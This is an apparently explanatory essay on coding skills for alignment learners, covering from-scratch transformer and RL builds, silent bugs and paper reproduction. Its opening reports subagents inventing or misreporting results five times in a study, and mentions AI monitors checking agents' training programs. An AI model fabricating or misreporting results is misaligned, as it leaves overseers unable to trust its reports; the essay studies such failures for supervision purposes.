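The case against learning to code starts with the claim that agents can already write the code that alignment research needs. Both studies support this for experiments of moderate size, and Kirgis and colleagues add that agents have become much better at reproducing published work. But code that appears to work can still be incorrect. Kirgis and colleagues read all the code their agents committed and found no significant attempt to game the evaluation, but they did not report a count of silent bugs. Subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case because it had been instructed to check.

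Agents will probably keep improving, so a skill that takes a year to learn may be worth little by the time the learner has it. This is a reasonable expectation for routine coding, and the organisations that MATS interviewed shared it. It is a serious concern for anyone whose main advantage is writing standard training loops quickly.

The argument also depends on the assumption that people learn to code only to produce code. Balepur and colleagues' results count against this. Among students who used the agent, those who scored higher on an initial test of web programming knowledge produced pages that were no more accurate, but they understood their pages better. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the weaker students would understand their pages as well if they learned more web programming.

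Finally, the argument depends on learners having a better use for their time, such as reading an agent's code or studying research design. This is partly right, since memorising function names has lost much of its value, and Shen and Tamkin themselves expect recall of syntax to matter less than high-level design. It is less clear that people can learn to read and debug code without writing any. The two participants who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it scored 86%, which is encouraging, but two people are far too few to base a course of study on.

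### The reply from supervision

A common reply is that somebody has to supervise the agents, and that people cannot check work they could not do themselves. The MATS interviews give this some support, since managers reported that senior engineers use AI tools better because they recognise bad designs. Shen and Tamkin make a similar argument, and they found the largest loss in debugging skill, which a supervisor would need.

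But the two NeurIPS papers failed because reviewers objected to hand-picked data, weak tests and conclusions that did not follow, not to coding mistakes. Someone with good research judgement and modest programming skills could have made most of these objections, so the study is better evidence for learning experimental design than for learning PyTorch. Coding knowledge helps when the problem is visible only in the code, for example if the paper describes a random sample but the program takes the first 200 rows.

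Another difficulty is that nobody can read 1,601 training programs closely. Chen and colleagues used one AI monitor to check each program against the rules and another to compare it with the agent's written description. People can still inspect a sample or the winning method, but most of their influence comes from the tests they design beforehand.

Even careful supervisors may miss errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks without a clear measure of success, and that agents could make systematic mistakes on them that neither people nor other agents notice. Researchers would then trust an unsafe system. More practice in PyTorch would not solve this if everyone had agreed to measure the wrong thing.

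The reply also lacks a direct test. A suitable experiment would plant silent bugs in training code written by an agent, then compare how many are found by people who learned with AI and by people who learned without it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz is only a rough substitute, because its questions were short and participants knew they were looking for answers, whereas a supervisor has to suspect a problem without being asked about it.

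Until someone runs that experiment, the safest skills to practise are those that people used in both studies of agents: judging whether the data could answer the question, choosing several measures that would not all fail in the same way, and keeping a test hidden from the agent. A learner can practise these on a small scale with an agent. Before asking it to train a probe for true and false statements, they can set aside statements on a topic the training data do not cover, write down the accuracy that guessing would give, and decide what result would make them reject the probe. They need enough PyTorch to confirm that the program excluded those statements from training, which may mean reading twenty lines of code they did not write.

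## Building small models from scratch

People can prepare to check an agent's training code by writing a small model on their own. A **from-scratch implementation** is a known model or algorithm that a person writes from basic operations instead of calling a ready-made version. Teachers differ on which operations count as basic, and their choice changes what the exercise teaches.

### Three levels of "from scratch"

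At the lowest level, the learner also writes the code that computes gradients. A recent example is *microgpt*, by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has published teaching code for years. It is a Python file of about 200 lines that trains a tiny language model on a list of names and then invents new ones, without any deep-learning framework. Each number in the network is an object that stores its value, the numbers it came from, and its derivative with respect to each of them. For a product a × b, those derivatives are b and a. The backward pass works as it does in PyTorch, and its core is one line:

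```python
child.grad += local_grad * v.grad
```

The plus sign in `+=` is easy to overlook when writing code that accumulates gradients. If a = 3, the derivative of a × a is 6, because a contributes 3 through each factor. With `=` instead, the second contribution overwrites the first and the result is 3. A transformer uses most of its values more than once, so this mistake would make many gradients wrong without raising an error message.

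The learner can check any gradient by changing a parameter slightly and measuring how much the loss changes. In the three-parameter network from the background section, the gradient for w₂ was −6. Raising w₂ by 0.01 gives a loss of 2.1904, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 2.3104. Dividing the difference, −0.12, by the total change in w₂, 0.02, gives −6. One reader of microgpt derived the gradients by hand for an array-based version, checked them this way, and reported a maximum error of about one billionth.

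This level explains what `backward` does and why PyTorch adds gradients together. It teaches little about tensors because microgpt handles one number at a time, which also makes it slow. The reader's array version ran about 250 times faster.

At the middle level, PyTorch supplies tensors and gradients, and the learner writes attention, normalisation and the other layers as matrix operations. Most of the work is tracking what each tensor dimension represents, so the learner finds out what every intermediate number in a transformer means.

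At the highest level of abstraction, the learner assembles ready-made layers such as `nn.Linear` and `nn.LayerNorm`. PyTorch also has a complete transformer layer, so the learner can train a language model without writing the attention formula. This is good practice for data handling, training loops and the framework's conventions, but the learner can do it without understanding how each layer works.

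University assignments differ in how much students must build themselves. Stanford's *CS 224N Winter 2026 Assignment 3* (2026) has students code a transformer "(almost) from scratch" and start training it on a laptop. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 1* (2026), adapted from another Stanford course, also has them write the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the loss function and the optimiser.

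For interpretability researchers, the middle level is probably the best use of time, since their work involves reading and changing the intermediate numbers. People who mainly fine-tune models may get more from working at the highest level with a messy dataset.

### The parts of GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is the usual model to build because it is small enough for a laptop to run and OpenAI published its weights.

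The model begins with two tables whose rows each hold 768 numbers. The token embedding table has a row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The position embedding table has a row for each of 1,024 positions, so the model cannot process longer texts. For every token in the input, the program looks up one row in each table and adds the two rows. Without the position table, the first layer's attention would have no information about word order beyond which tokens came earlier.

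The sums form the residual stream, which then passes through 12 layers. Each layer does two things:

```python
x = x + attention(norm1(x))
x = x + mlp(norm2(x))
```

The additions are called residual connections. They let each layer adjust the existing numbers instead of replacing them, and give the gradient a direct path back to the early layers.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. For each token, the program subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias.

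Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each of the 12 heads multiplies every token's normalised list by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers. The program compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, and a close match means that more of the other token's value gets copied over. For a whole text, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

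softmax(QKᵀ/√64 + mask) V

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The scores are first divided by √64 because each query and key has 64 entries. If those entries are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the dot product of a query and a key has a standard deviation of 8, and without the division softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single token.

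The mask is a table with 0 where a token may use another token's value and −∞ where it may not. In a **causal mask**, every later token gets −∞, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

### Attention over three tokens

Take the text "The cat sat" and a head with lists of two numbers instead of 64, so that the divisor is √2.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
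| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| sat | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The dot product of the query for "sat" with the key for "The" is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. It is 2 with the key for "cat" and 1 with the key for "sat". Dividing by √2 gives 0, 1.41 and 0.71. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 4.11 and 2.03, which add up to 7.14. Dividing each by this sum gives the weights 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28. The head's output for "sat" is 0.14 × (1, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1), or about (0.42, 0.86).

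For "cat", the scaled scores are 0.71, 1.41 and 1.41. The mask removes the third, leaving weights of 0.33 for "The" and 0.67 for "cat". "The" can attend only to itself, so that weight is 1.

In PyTorch, one head takes a few lines (without the biases):

```python
def head(x, W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O):            # x: (tokens, 768)
    q, k, v = x @ W_Q, x @ W_K, x @ W_V      # each: (tokens, 64)
    scores = q @ k.T / 64 ** 0.5             # (tokens, tokens)
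    later = torch.triu(torch.ones_like(scores), diagonal=1).bool()
    weights = scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf")).softmax(dim=-1)
    return weights @ v @ W_O                 # (tokens, 768)
```

The mask has to come before the softmax. If the learner computes the weights first and then sets the forbidden ones to zero, the row for "cat" becomes 0.20, 0.40 and 0, which no longer adds to 1. The first two weights also still depend on "sat", so some information about it leaks through.

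After attention, the feed-forward layer (`mlp` in the code) processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the non-linear function GELU, and reduces the result back to 768. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

After the twelfth layer, the program normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the transpose of the token embedding table. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, at each position, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

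### Counting the parameters

A learner can now predict exactly how many parameters the model should have.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Queries, keys and values, per layer | 768 × 2,304 + 2,304 | 1,771,776 |
| Output projection, per layer | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 3,072 × 768 + 768 | 4,722,432 |
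| Two normalisations, per layer | 2 × (768 + 768) | 3,072 |
| All 12 layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 768 + 768 | 1,536 |
| **Total** | | **124,439,808** |

The output step adds no parameters because it reuses the token embeddings. *GPT-2 implementation* describes a model that had 160 million parameters instead of the expected 120 million or so because it used a separate output table. A second table adds 38.6 million parameters, which brings the total to 163 million.

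Checking the parameter count reveals a missing bias or a layer of the wrong size, but not a mistake in a step that has no parameters, such as the causal mask, the division by √64 or the residual connections.

### Checking the build

The first check is the shape of each tensor. For 32 texts of 10 tokens, the residual stream should be 32 × 10 × 768, the attention weights 32 × 12 × 10 × 10, and the logits 32 × 10 × 50,257. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes* explains that the attention weights have two token axes, one for queries and one for keys. Both have the same length, and applying softmax along the wrong one gives a tensor with the right shape but the wrong values. It also helps to avoid a batch of 10 texts with 10 tokens each, since the program could swap texts and tokens without raising an error.

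The second check is the loss before training, which should be close to ln 50,257, or 10.8. It is usually slightly higher, around 11, because random starting weights do not give every token exactly the same probability. A much larger value often means the starting weights are badly scaled. Karpathy's video *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)* sets their standard deviation to 0.02, while PyTorch's default for embedding tables is 1. GPT-2 uses the same table for its output, so keeping this default can produce a first loss in the hundreds.

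Next, the learner trains repeatedly on a single batch. A network with 124 million parameters can easily memorise a few hundred tokens, so the loss should approach zero. If the loss gets stuck, some part of the network is probably not receiving gradients, or the optimiser is not updating it. The loss can also level off harmlessly when two texts in the batch start with the same token and continue differently, because no model can predict both second tokens with certainty.

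The most demanding check is to load OpenAI's published weights into the new code and compare its outputs with those of a known correct version. *Building GPT-2 from Scratch* compares next-token predictions on a few prompts. *GPT-2 From Scratch* also compares the activations after each block, so a mismatch shows which part is wrong. Karpathy's *test gpt2*, written for a C version of the model, compares the logits and also provides stored gradients to check against. The numbers will differ in the last few decimal places because the order of additions affects rounding.

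Two details often prevent a learner's GPT-2 from matching the original model's outputs. Hugging Face's copy of GPT-2 stores each layer's weight matrices transposed relative to PyTorch's `nn.Linear`. Three of the four matrices are rectangular and cause an error if the learner forgets to transpose them, but the attention output projection is 768 × 768 and loads without an error. GPT-2 also uses an approximation of GELU, and PyTorch's default version gives slightly different outputs.

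If a reimplementation loaded with published weights matches the original model's outputs on a prompt of several tokens, that is strong evidence that the mask, scaling and normalisation are right. This comparison doesn't test the training code, because the published weights were trained with someone else's code.

### When the causal mask is missing

Without the mask, the weights for "cat" in the example would be 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. The model is supposed to predict "sat" at that position, but 40% of the head's output would come from "sat" itself.

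During training, the network soon learns to copy the answer from the next position, and the loss quickly falls far too low. Mintlify's *Reproducing GPT2* gives an expected final loss of about 2.85 for a model of this size after four days of training on eight GPUs. No language model can reach a loss near zero on ordinary web text. Testing on held-out text does not reveal the problem, because the network can copy the next token there too, so the training and test losses both look excellent.

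The fault shows up when the model generates text. The last position has no next token to copy, and the network has learned to do little else, so it tends to produce repetitive or meaningless text.

A direct, one-line test for whether a model uses later tokens is to change the last token of an input and check that the outputs at all earlier positions stay the same. Another is to train on sequences with a known best loss. For example, each sequence could be eight random numbers from 0 to 99, followed by the same numbers in reverse. Of the 15 predictions, seven are guesses, with an average loss of at least ln 100 = 4.61 each, and a good model can get the other eight right. The best possible average is therefore 7/15 × 4.61, or 2.15. A correctly built model should approach this value, and one that goes clearly below it on fresh sequences must be using the tokens it is supposed to predict.

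A similar curve appears if the mask is right but the learner forgets to shift the targets by one position, so the model is trained to predict the token it just received. The generated text then repeats the last token, but the test with the changed token still passes. A learner who has made both mistakes knows to check the targets as well as the mask.

Microgpt has no causal mask. It processes a name one letter at a time and stores the keys and values of the letters so far, so there are no later letters to hide. This shortens the code, but someone who learns only from microgpt never writes the mask, which is the step that causes this bug.

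### A small reinforcement-learning agent

The second standard exercise is to train a small agent by reinforcement learning. In CartPole, a simulated cart balances a pole, and the agent pushes the cart left or right at every step. It receives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls. The simplest method, called REINFORCE or vanilla policy gradient, lets the agent play, and then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The loss for one action is

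−ln(probability of the action) × reward that followed

In policy-gradient training, the loss is a poor guide to whether the code works. If an untrained agent pushes left with probability 0.5 and then collects 20 points, the loss for that action is −ln(0.5) × 20, or about 13.9. If a better agent pushes left with probability 0.9 and then collects 200 points, the loss is −ln(0.9) × 200, or about 21. The loss has risen even though the agent scores ten times as much. The data also change as the agent improves, so a learner can't check the code by having the network memorise a fixed batch. A learner could test the network against published weights, but that wouldn't test the training procedure, which is the difficult part.

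In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, Achiam (2018) warned that broken reinforcement-learning code almost always fails silently. He advised learners to write the shortest correct version of each main algorithm, starting with REINFORCE, which takes about 80 lines. For debugging, he recommended simple tasks that give a result in under five minutes. When an agent fails, he wrote, learners should assume there is a bug before adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Some bugs do no visible harm in one environment, so he also recommended testing in several.

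Chance makes the results harder to interpret. Achiam recommended at least three runs with different random seeds, and ten or more for a thorough test, because two groups of runs of the same program can differ enough to look like two different algorithms. A single run, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether the code is correct.

In OpenAI's *Exercises*, which accompany Achiam's essay, the checks get weaker as the task grows. The first exercise, a formula for probabilities, has an automatic test that compares the learner's outputs with correct ones. For the second, a network that chooses actions, the agent has to average more than 500 points over its last five rounds of training, or reach the maximum of 1,000. The third, the core of a complete algorithm, has no automatic check, only rough target scores that OpenAI describes as anecdotal.

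A later exercise contains a deliberate silent bug in DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the reward that will follow. The learner runs the correct and faulty versions with three seeds each, compares the curves, and tries to find the bug without looking at the correct code. The bug is the shape mismatch from the forum thread about sines. The critic returns a table with one column, while the rewards come as a plain list.

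Here, the critic should learn that the value of action i is rᵢ + γqᵢ, where rᵢ is its immediate reward, qᵢ is the estimated value of what comes next, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Broadcasting pairs every qᵢ with every reward in the batch, so as long as no episode ends, the best estimate becomes r̄ + γqᵢ, where r̄ is the average reward. If a batch contains two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, the critic learns a reward of 0.5 for both. The difference between their rewards is lost, but the critic's loss can still fall. OpenAI asks as a bonus question whether any settings would have hidden the bug. A batch size of 1 would, since the average of one reward is that reward.

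*Challenges of Spinning Up* (2023) describes a different experience with the same algorithm. A bug in the author's DDPG implementation led to a poor critic and very poor behaviour, and after the author fixed it, the scores closely matched OpenAI's published ones. The author valued the practice in turning ambiguous mathematics into code but thought they had waited too long to look at a reference implementation, because descriptions of algorithms sometimes leave out important details.

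### From Spinning Up to microgpt

OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, the collection that includes Achiam's essay and the exercises, in November 2018, partly to bring people into safety research. It argues that safety methods have to be compatible with the kind of AI that people actually build, which at the time seemed likely to involve deep reinforcement learning, and that this was harder to get into than deep learning in general. The collection offered short standalone implementations, which some readers used to check their own. One of them, in *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, traced their project to 80,000 Hours interviews, including one with Daniel Ziegler, who had gone from six weeks of such study to a job at OpenAI. OpenAI now only fixes serious bugs in the collection.

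Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, wrote a curriculum better suited to language models. Each of its nine topics has papers and an exercise. The first topic is transformers, and later ones include scaling laws (how the loss falls as models grow), reinforcement learning and interpretability. Hilton expected the curriculum to be hard for most newcomers, especially without a mentor. Nanda and Smith say it is probably a good use of time but more than people strictly need for interpretability.

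*Replicating Decoder-only Transformer by using William Shakespeare Corpus* describes a learner who spent about 20 hours on the first topic and could then build the model end to end and write PyTorch more fluently. The learner worked through seven topics, one of them only in part, in about 134 hours. In the alignment topic, they could not get a model trained with human feedback to beat the original. They suspected that the model and dataset were too small, but because the curriculum has no official solutions, they could not be sure their code was correct.

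Karpathy's teaching code has developed in two directions. Julio's *Demystifying AI* traces the first from micrograd, a small program for computing gradients, through makemore, which generates text letter by letter, and nanoGPT to microgpt, published on 12 February 2026. Karpathy's video course *Zero to Hero* builds up to a GPT in a similar way. The second direction is closer to real training. The overview *nanoGPT* describes about 300 lines of code for the model and 300 for training, which can reproduce GPT-2 Small. nanoGPT's successor, nanochat, adds the later stages that turn a language model into a chatbot.

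Reproducing GPT-2 Small with nanoGPT takes four days on eight data-centre GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, which is too much for an exercise. Microgpt has only 4,192 parameters. Its first loss should be near ln 27, or 3.3, because it chooses among 27 tokens (26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name). But it replaces GPT-2's normalisation and GELU with simpler functions and leaves out the biases, so a learner cannot check it against GPT-2's published weights. The middle-level build of GPT-2 is still the best choice for that check.

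### Is it worth doing now?

The case for building a transformer is that reading about one gives people a false sense of understanding. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes reading a popular illustrated guide and still not being able to say how queries differed from keys. Its author then spent an evening choosing every weight of a tiny transformer by hand so that it would continue a simple sequence, and felt that the exercise had helped. Researchers at Transformer Circuits, an interpretability publication, wrote similar exercises and found that these helped their own understanding. Nanda and Smith go further and say that anyone who can code and train a tiny GPT-2 basically understands the architecture fully.

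That last claim is too strong if the learner followed a tutorial line by line, or if their implementation has never passed a test it could have failed. It is more plausible if they predicted the tensor shapes and initial loss, and found the cause when a number was wrong.

Researchers hardly ever build models from scratch at work, but having done so can help them study existing ones. *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* loads GPT-2 Small with the library TransformerLens in one line and gets a dictionary of almost all its activations in another. The researcher still has to pick the right entry from many, including the attention pattern and the residual stream before and after each layer. Somebody who has written attention by hand is less likely to confuse a head's output with the output of the whole attention layer. Evaluation researchers who only send text to an API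 never have to pick activations, so they have little reason to build a model from scratch.

Answers are also easy to find. In August 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *Blog and Notes* reported that his repository of code for building language models from scratch had passed 100,000 stars on GitHub. Worked solutions existed before AI, though, and they are useful to a learner who has made a serious attempt. *Challenges of Spinning Up* expresses regret at not having used them sooner.

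The strongest objection is that an agent can write the whole model in minutes. Karpathy's projects suggest how quickly this changed. In October 2025, as Simon Willison reported, he said that coding models kept misunderstanding nanochat's code because it did not follow the usual patterns. In March 2026, according to the transcript in *Andrej Karpathy on the future of education* (Paradžik, 2026), he said he had asked an agent to reduce a language model to its simplest form. He said it could not produce anything like microgpt, though it could understand and explain the finished file. On 23 March, a reader of that interview commented below the microgpt code that an agent had written a clear equivalent with only high-level guidance. That agent had microgpt to imitate, which makes the task easier, but any agent a learner uses has it too.

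Karpathy concludes that teachers should explain things to agents and let agents explain them to people. He no longer makes videos about code this short, since anyone can ask an agent to go through it. According to notes on the same interview, *The Loopy Era of AI* (2026), he had barely typed any code himself since December 2025. By then he had spent more than a decade writing neural networks, so his example is weak evidence about whether a beginner can skip that stage.

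Reimplementing GPT-2 is useful only for what the learner remembers, since nobody needs another copy of the model. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that learners write the attention function themselves and let an AI agent explain a failed check or download the weights.

Once the build matches the published weights, the learner can also ask an agent to plant one silent bug without revealing it, then try to find it with as few checks as possible. OpenAI's DDPG exercise did this with a single bug, but an agent can supply a different one every day. This kind of debugging is closer to the work that remains for people, because the learner practises choosing tests that distinguish between explanations. There is no evidence yet on whether it teaches more than building does.

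The evidence that building small models helps with research is weak. Most of it comes from learners' own accounts, such as the one describing the 20-hour Shakespeare exercise, and from confidence ratings by participants in ARENA, a bootcamp that includes a transformer build. People who finish such a project and write about it are more likely to have enjoyed it and to have been capable from the start. No study has compared people who built a transformer with people who spent the same 20 hours running experiments on an existing one. Universities still assigned the exercise in spring 2026, which shows that teachers believe in it, though they may also assign it because they can grade it.

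A person who has debugged a causal mask will probably recognise a suspiciously low loss in someone else's language model, since the situation is nearly the same. Building a small model is much less likely to improve experimental design or the choice of research questions, because it gives no practice in either. Reviewers rejected the agents' two NeurIPS papers for weaknesses in those areas. A learner who wants to do interpretability or train models can reasonably spend a week on the build, and should stop when the outputs match rather than build a second architecture.

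## Reproducing published papers

**Paper reproduction** means obtaining a published result again, either by rerunning the original code or by reimplementing the method from the paper. Learners can check their work against the published result, much as someone rebuilding GPT-2 can check against OpenAI's weights, but the published result may be wrong and the instructions are often incomplete.

Suppose a paper reports that a linear probe detects false statements with 90% accuracy, and a learner downloads the code, runs it and also gets 90%. This is good practice in installing and reading other people's code, and it shows that the code produces the reported number. But if some test statements also appear in the training data, the rerun repeats that mistake.

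Instead of rerunning a paper's code, a learner can write a new program from the text and make a new split of the data. Reimplementing trains people to turn prose and formulas into code and to debug the result. Matching results are stronger evidence than a rerun would provide, because two separately written programs are less likely to contain the same bug. If the results differ, the fault may lie in the original code, the new code, or a detail that the paper left out.

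Extending the result means trying something the paper does not cover, such as statements on a new topic. If accuracy falls to 60% there, the paper's claim holds less widely than it seemed to. This trains experimental design, since the learner has to decide what to change, what to keep fixed and which outcome would count against the claim. An extension has no published number to compare with, so it makes sense to reproduce the original result first.

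A useful exercise between rerunning a paper's code and reimplementing it is to delete the function that contains the method's main idea, rewrite it from the paper, and compare its outputs with the original's. Because the rest of the code stays the same, any difference comes from that function. *NatureBench* (2026) mentions a similar test for AI agents, AutoExperiment, which hides more and more of a paper's code.

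*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to check whether code, data and trained weights had been released for 687 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. All three were available for 33% of the papers. Another 44% lacked the weights, so anyone reproducing them has to train the model, and 13% lacked the code.

### Which paper, and when to open the code

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, advises beginners to pick the paper that will teach them most and to start very simple. He thinks it is much better to finish too soon than to get stuck halfway, because the aim is a working result to show other people. Someone new to machine learning should probably avoid reinforcement learning and alignment papers at first, and choose something like classifying small images. The results should be similar to the paper's, but Ngo warns that authors sometimes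 omit details or report their luckiest random seeds. A learner who is stuck for no clear reason can email the authors with specific questions. Once the learner has reproduced the results, Ngo suggests running the same algorithm on new data or adding small improvements, and logging everything.

Ngo gave this advice when GPT-3 was among the most advanced models. His preference for small projects has held up better than his warning about alignment papers, since many of those papers can now be reproduced with only a probe or a short fine-tuning run on a small model.

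He doesn't set a number of hours, but Daniel Ziegler's preparation for OpenAI, described earlier, gives a rough scale. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, he and his housemate read 20 to 30 papers, spending about two hours on each, including discussion, and spent 2 to 10 days on each algorithm they implemented. For some algorithms, they stopped once they had a more or less working version. They got only one, PPO, close to the scores of OpenAI's published code, and to do so they searched that code for small details, such as how it preprocessed the agent's observations.

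They therefore studied the reference code closely only after their own version ran. A learner who waits can get stuck for too long, though, and so needs a rule for when to stop guessing. One option is to list every detail the paper leaves open, with a guess for each, and to check only those items in the reference code after a day without progress. The learner then finds out which guesses were wrong, which copying the code would not reveal.

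### Eight months on one paper

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used an early form of RLHF to train agents to play games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short video clips of the agent instead of pairs of replies, and the researchers called the reward model the reward predictor. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes reimplementing this system as a side project to improve his machine-learning skills.

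He expected it to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Getting the code to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first implementation. He used 442 hours of GPU time and several thousand hours of CPU time. He paid about $850 to rent machines and ran some of the work for free on his university's computers.

For a couple of months, training failed. Rahtz had normalised the pixel data for the agent but forgotten to do so for the reward predictor, and he had also made a mistake in normalising the rewards. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, but it could not have exposed the mistake in the rewards. Accuracy measures only how often the predictor gives the preferred clip in a pair the higher reward, and that stays the same if every reward is ten times too large. But an agent trained on those rewards receives updates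 of the wrong size.

He found the problem by investigating an unexpectedly large improvement. When he gave the predictor the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, performance improved much more than he could explain in such a simple environment. He stopped to ask why, and realised that subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero, which suggested that the problem was the scale of the pixel values.

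Rahtz missed a bug in parallel code for several months because he ignored a slight, steady fall in frames processed per second. He also found that his dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was switching off different parts for the two clips in a pair. Correcting this broke training completely, even though the predictor's accuracy looked the same.

The habit that helped Rahtz most was thinking longer before each run. When a program takes seconds, trying the first idea that comes to mind is faster than reasoning about it, but when a run takes ten hours, a week of guessing yields only a handful of answers. He began to spend up to an hour, and occasionally several days, listing possible causes of a problem and looking for the run that would best distinguish between them.

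To support this, he kept a log in four parts: the output he was working on, his thoughts about the problem, the question each ongoing run was meant to answer, and the results. Before starting a run, he asked how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that the run had failed, fixed the most likely cause and asked again.

A coding agent can now write the next fix within a minute, which makes it even more tempting to rerun before thinking, but the training run still takes just as long.

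Rahtz was unsure whether the project had been the best use of his time. His engineering had improved a lot, but he had wanted to become a better researcher and saw little progress there. He thought reading influential papers and writing critical analyses of them might have improved his judgement of ideas more. For someone who wants to improve at both engineering and research, he suggested finding an interesting paper with clean code and implementing an extension. He also advised choosing papers with few moving parts, and never writing one's own reinforcement-learning algorithm as a component of a larger system, because it is then impossible to know whether a bug is in the algorithm or the rest of the system.

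### Why reinforcement learning is hard to reproduce

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so the quality of that data depends on what the agent has learned so far. An agent that happens to learn something useful early gets better data from then on, and one that doesn't may never recover.

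*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) attributes much of the difficulty of reproducing results to randomness in the test environments and in the methods themselves. It argues that without significance measures and stricter reporting standards, readers can hardly tell whether an improvement over earlier work is real. A reader's notes on the paper, *henderson2018deep*, list other factors it investigates, including network architecture, reward scale and the choice between supposedly equivalent codebases.

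Rahtz ran into this randomness at the end of his project, when he reran settings that had once trained a dot to move to the centre of a square and only one run out of three succeeded. If that is the true rate, three runs of a correct program will all fail 30% of the time, and it takes eight runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and the Wilson interval introduced earlier puts it between 6% and 79%.

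Achiam's warning about comparing small groups of runs also applies to published results. Ten runs of one program can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. On average, about six of those splits will show a difference that looks significant at the usual 5% level, so researchers who choose which runs to report after seeing the results can easily mislead themselves.

Even with enough runs, the text of a paper may not contain the method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour, and many developers have used it for RLHF. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) lists what a programmer has to get right to match OpenAI's official code. That code changed over time, and so did its scores on two Atari games:

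| Version of OpenAI's code | Breakout | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 275 | 1,590 |
| Rewritten, 2018 | 114 | 1,299 |
| Last version, 2020 | 409 | 2,628 |

Someone who matched the 2018 score would have reproduced the official code and still missed the published result by more than half on Breakout.

One of the 37 details is epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient's running average by a measure of the gradient's typical size plus epsilon. OpenAI's code sets epsilon to 0.00001, which the paper never mentions, and PyTorch's default is a thousand times smaller. For a parameter whose gradients are steadily around 0.00001, OpenAI's value makes the step about half the size it would be with PyTorch's default.

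Another detail is dividing pixel values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Without this, the first update changes the agent's behaviour drastically. Rahtz made a similar mistake by leaving out normalisation.

A third concerns how the program divides its data into batches. PPO shuffles the data and then splits them, so it uses every example. Some programmers instead draw each batch at random from the whole set. With four batches of a quarter each, this leaves out about 32% of the examples on each pass (0.75⁴), and the program raises no error.

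Some of the 37 details hardly affect performance, and one, a limit on changes to the value estimates, may even reduce it. Someone reproducing the paper can't know in advance which details matter. In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over an older algorithm came from small additions in the code, not from the idea that gave PPO its name. RLHF on language models has the same problem. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) documents details of OpenAI's 2019 code that people often overlook when they rebuild it.

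### A first reproduction, step by step

A beginner can avoid most of this by reproducing just one number or curve that supports a paper's main claim and that a single GPU can produce within a day. In alignment research, a probe's accuracy, a patching plot or the effect of fine-tuning a small model can be suitable.

The steps for reproducing a paper are the same in other fields. SharpZO (Yang et al., 2025) is not an alignment method, but it is a good worked example because it has a clear target. It adapts CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to a new task without a backward pass. Salunkhe and colleagues used one of its results to test AI agents: 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in ten classes, after training on 16 labelled pictures per class.

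Before running anything, the learner writes down a **success criterion**, for example a five-run average within 2 percentage points of 79.42%. The 2-point margin is a judgement, but the learner has to make it beforehand, because after eight days of work it is tempting to accept 76%. The paper also claims that its two-stage method improves on alternatives, and matching one number doesn't test that. A second criterion could be that the full method beats a version without its first stage.

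**Building the baseline** here means measuring the unadapted CLIP model on the same test pictures, where guessing would score about 10%. If the model scores far from its published figure, the fault is in the data or the scoring, and work on the new method would be wasted.

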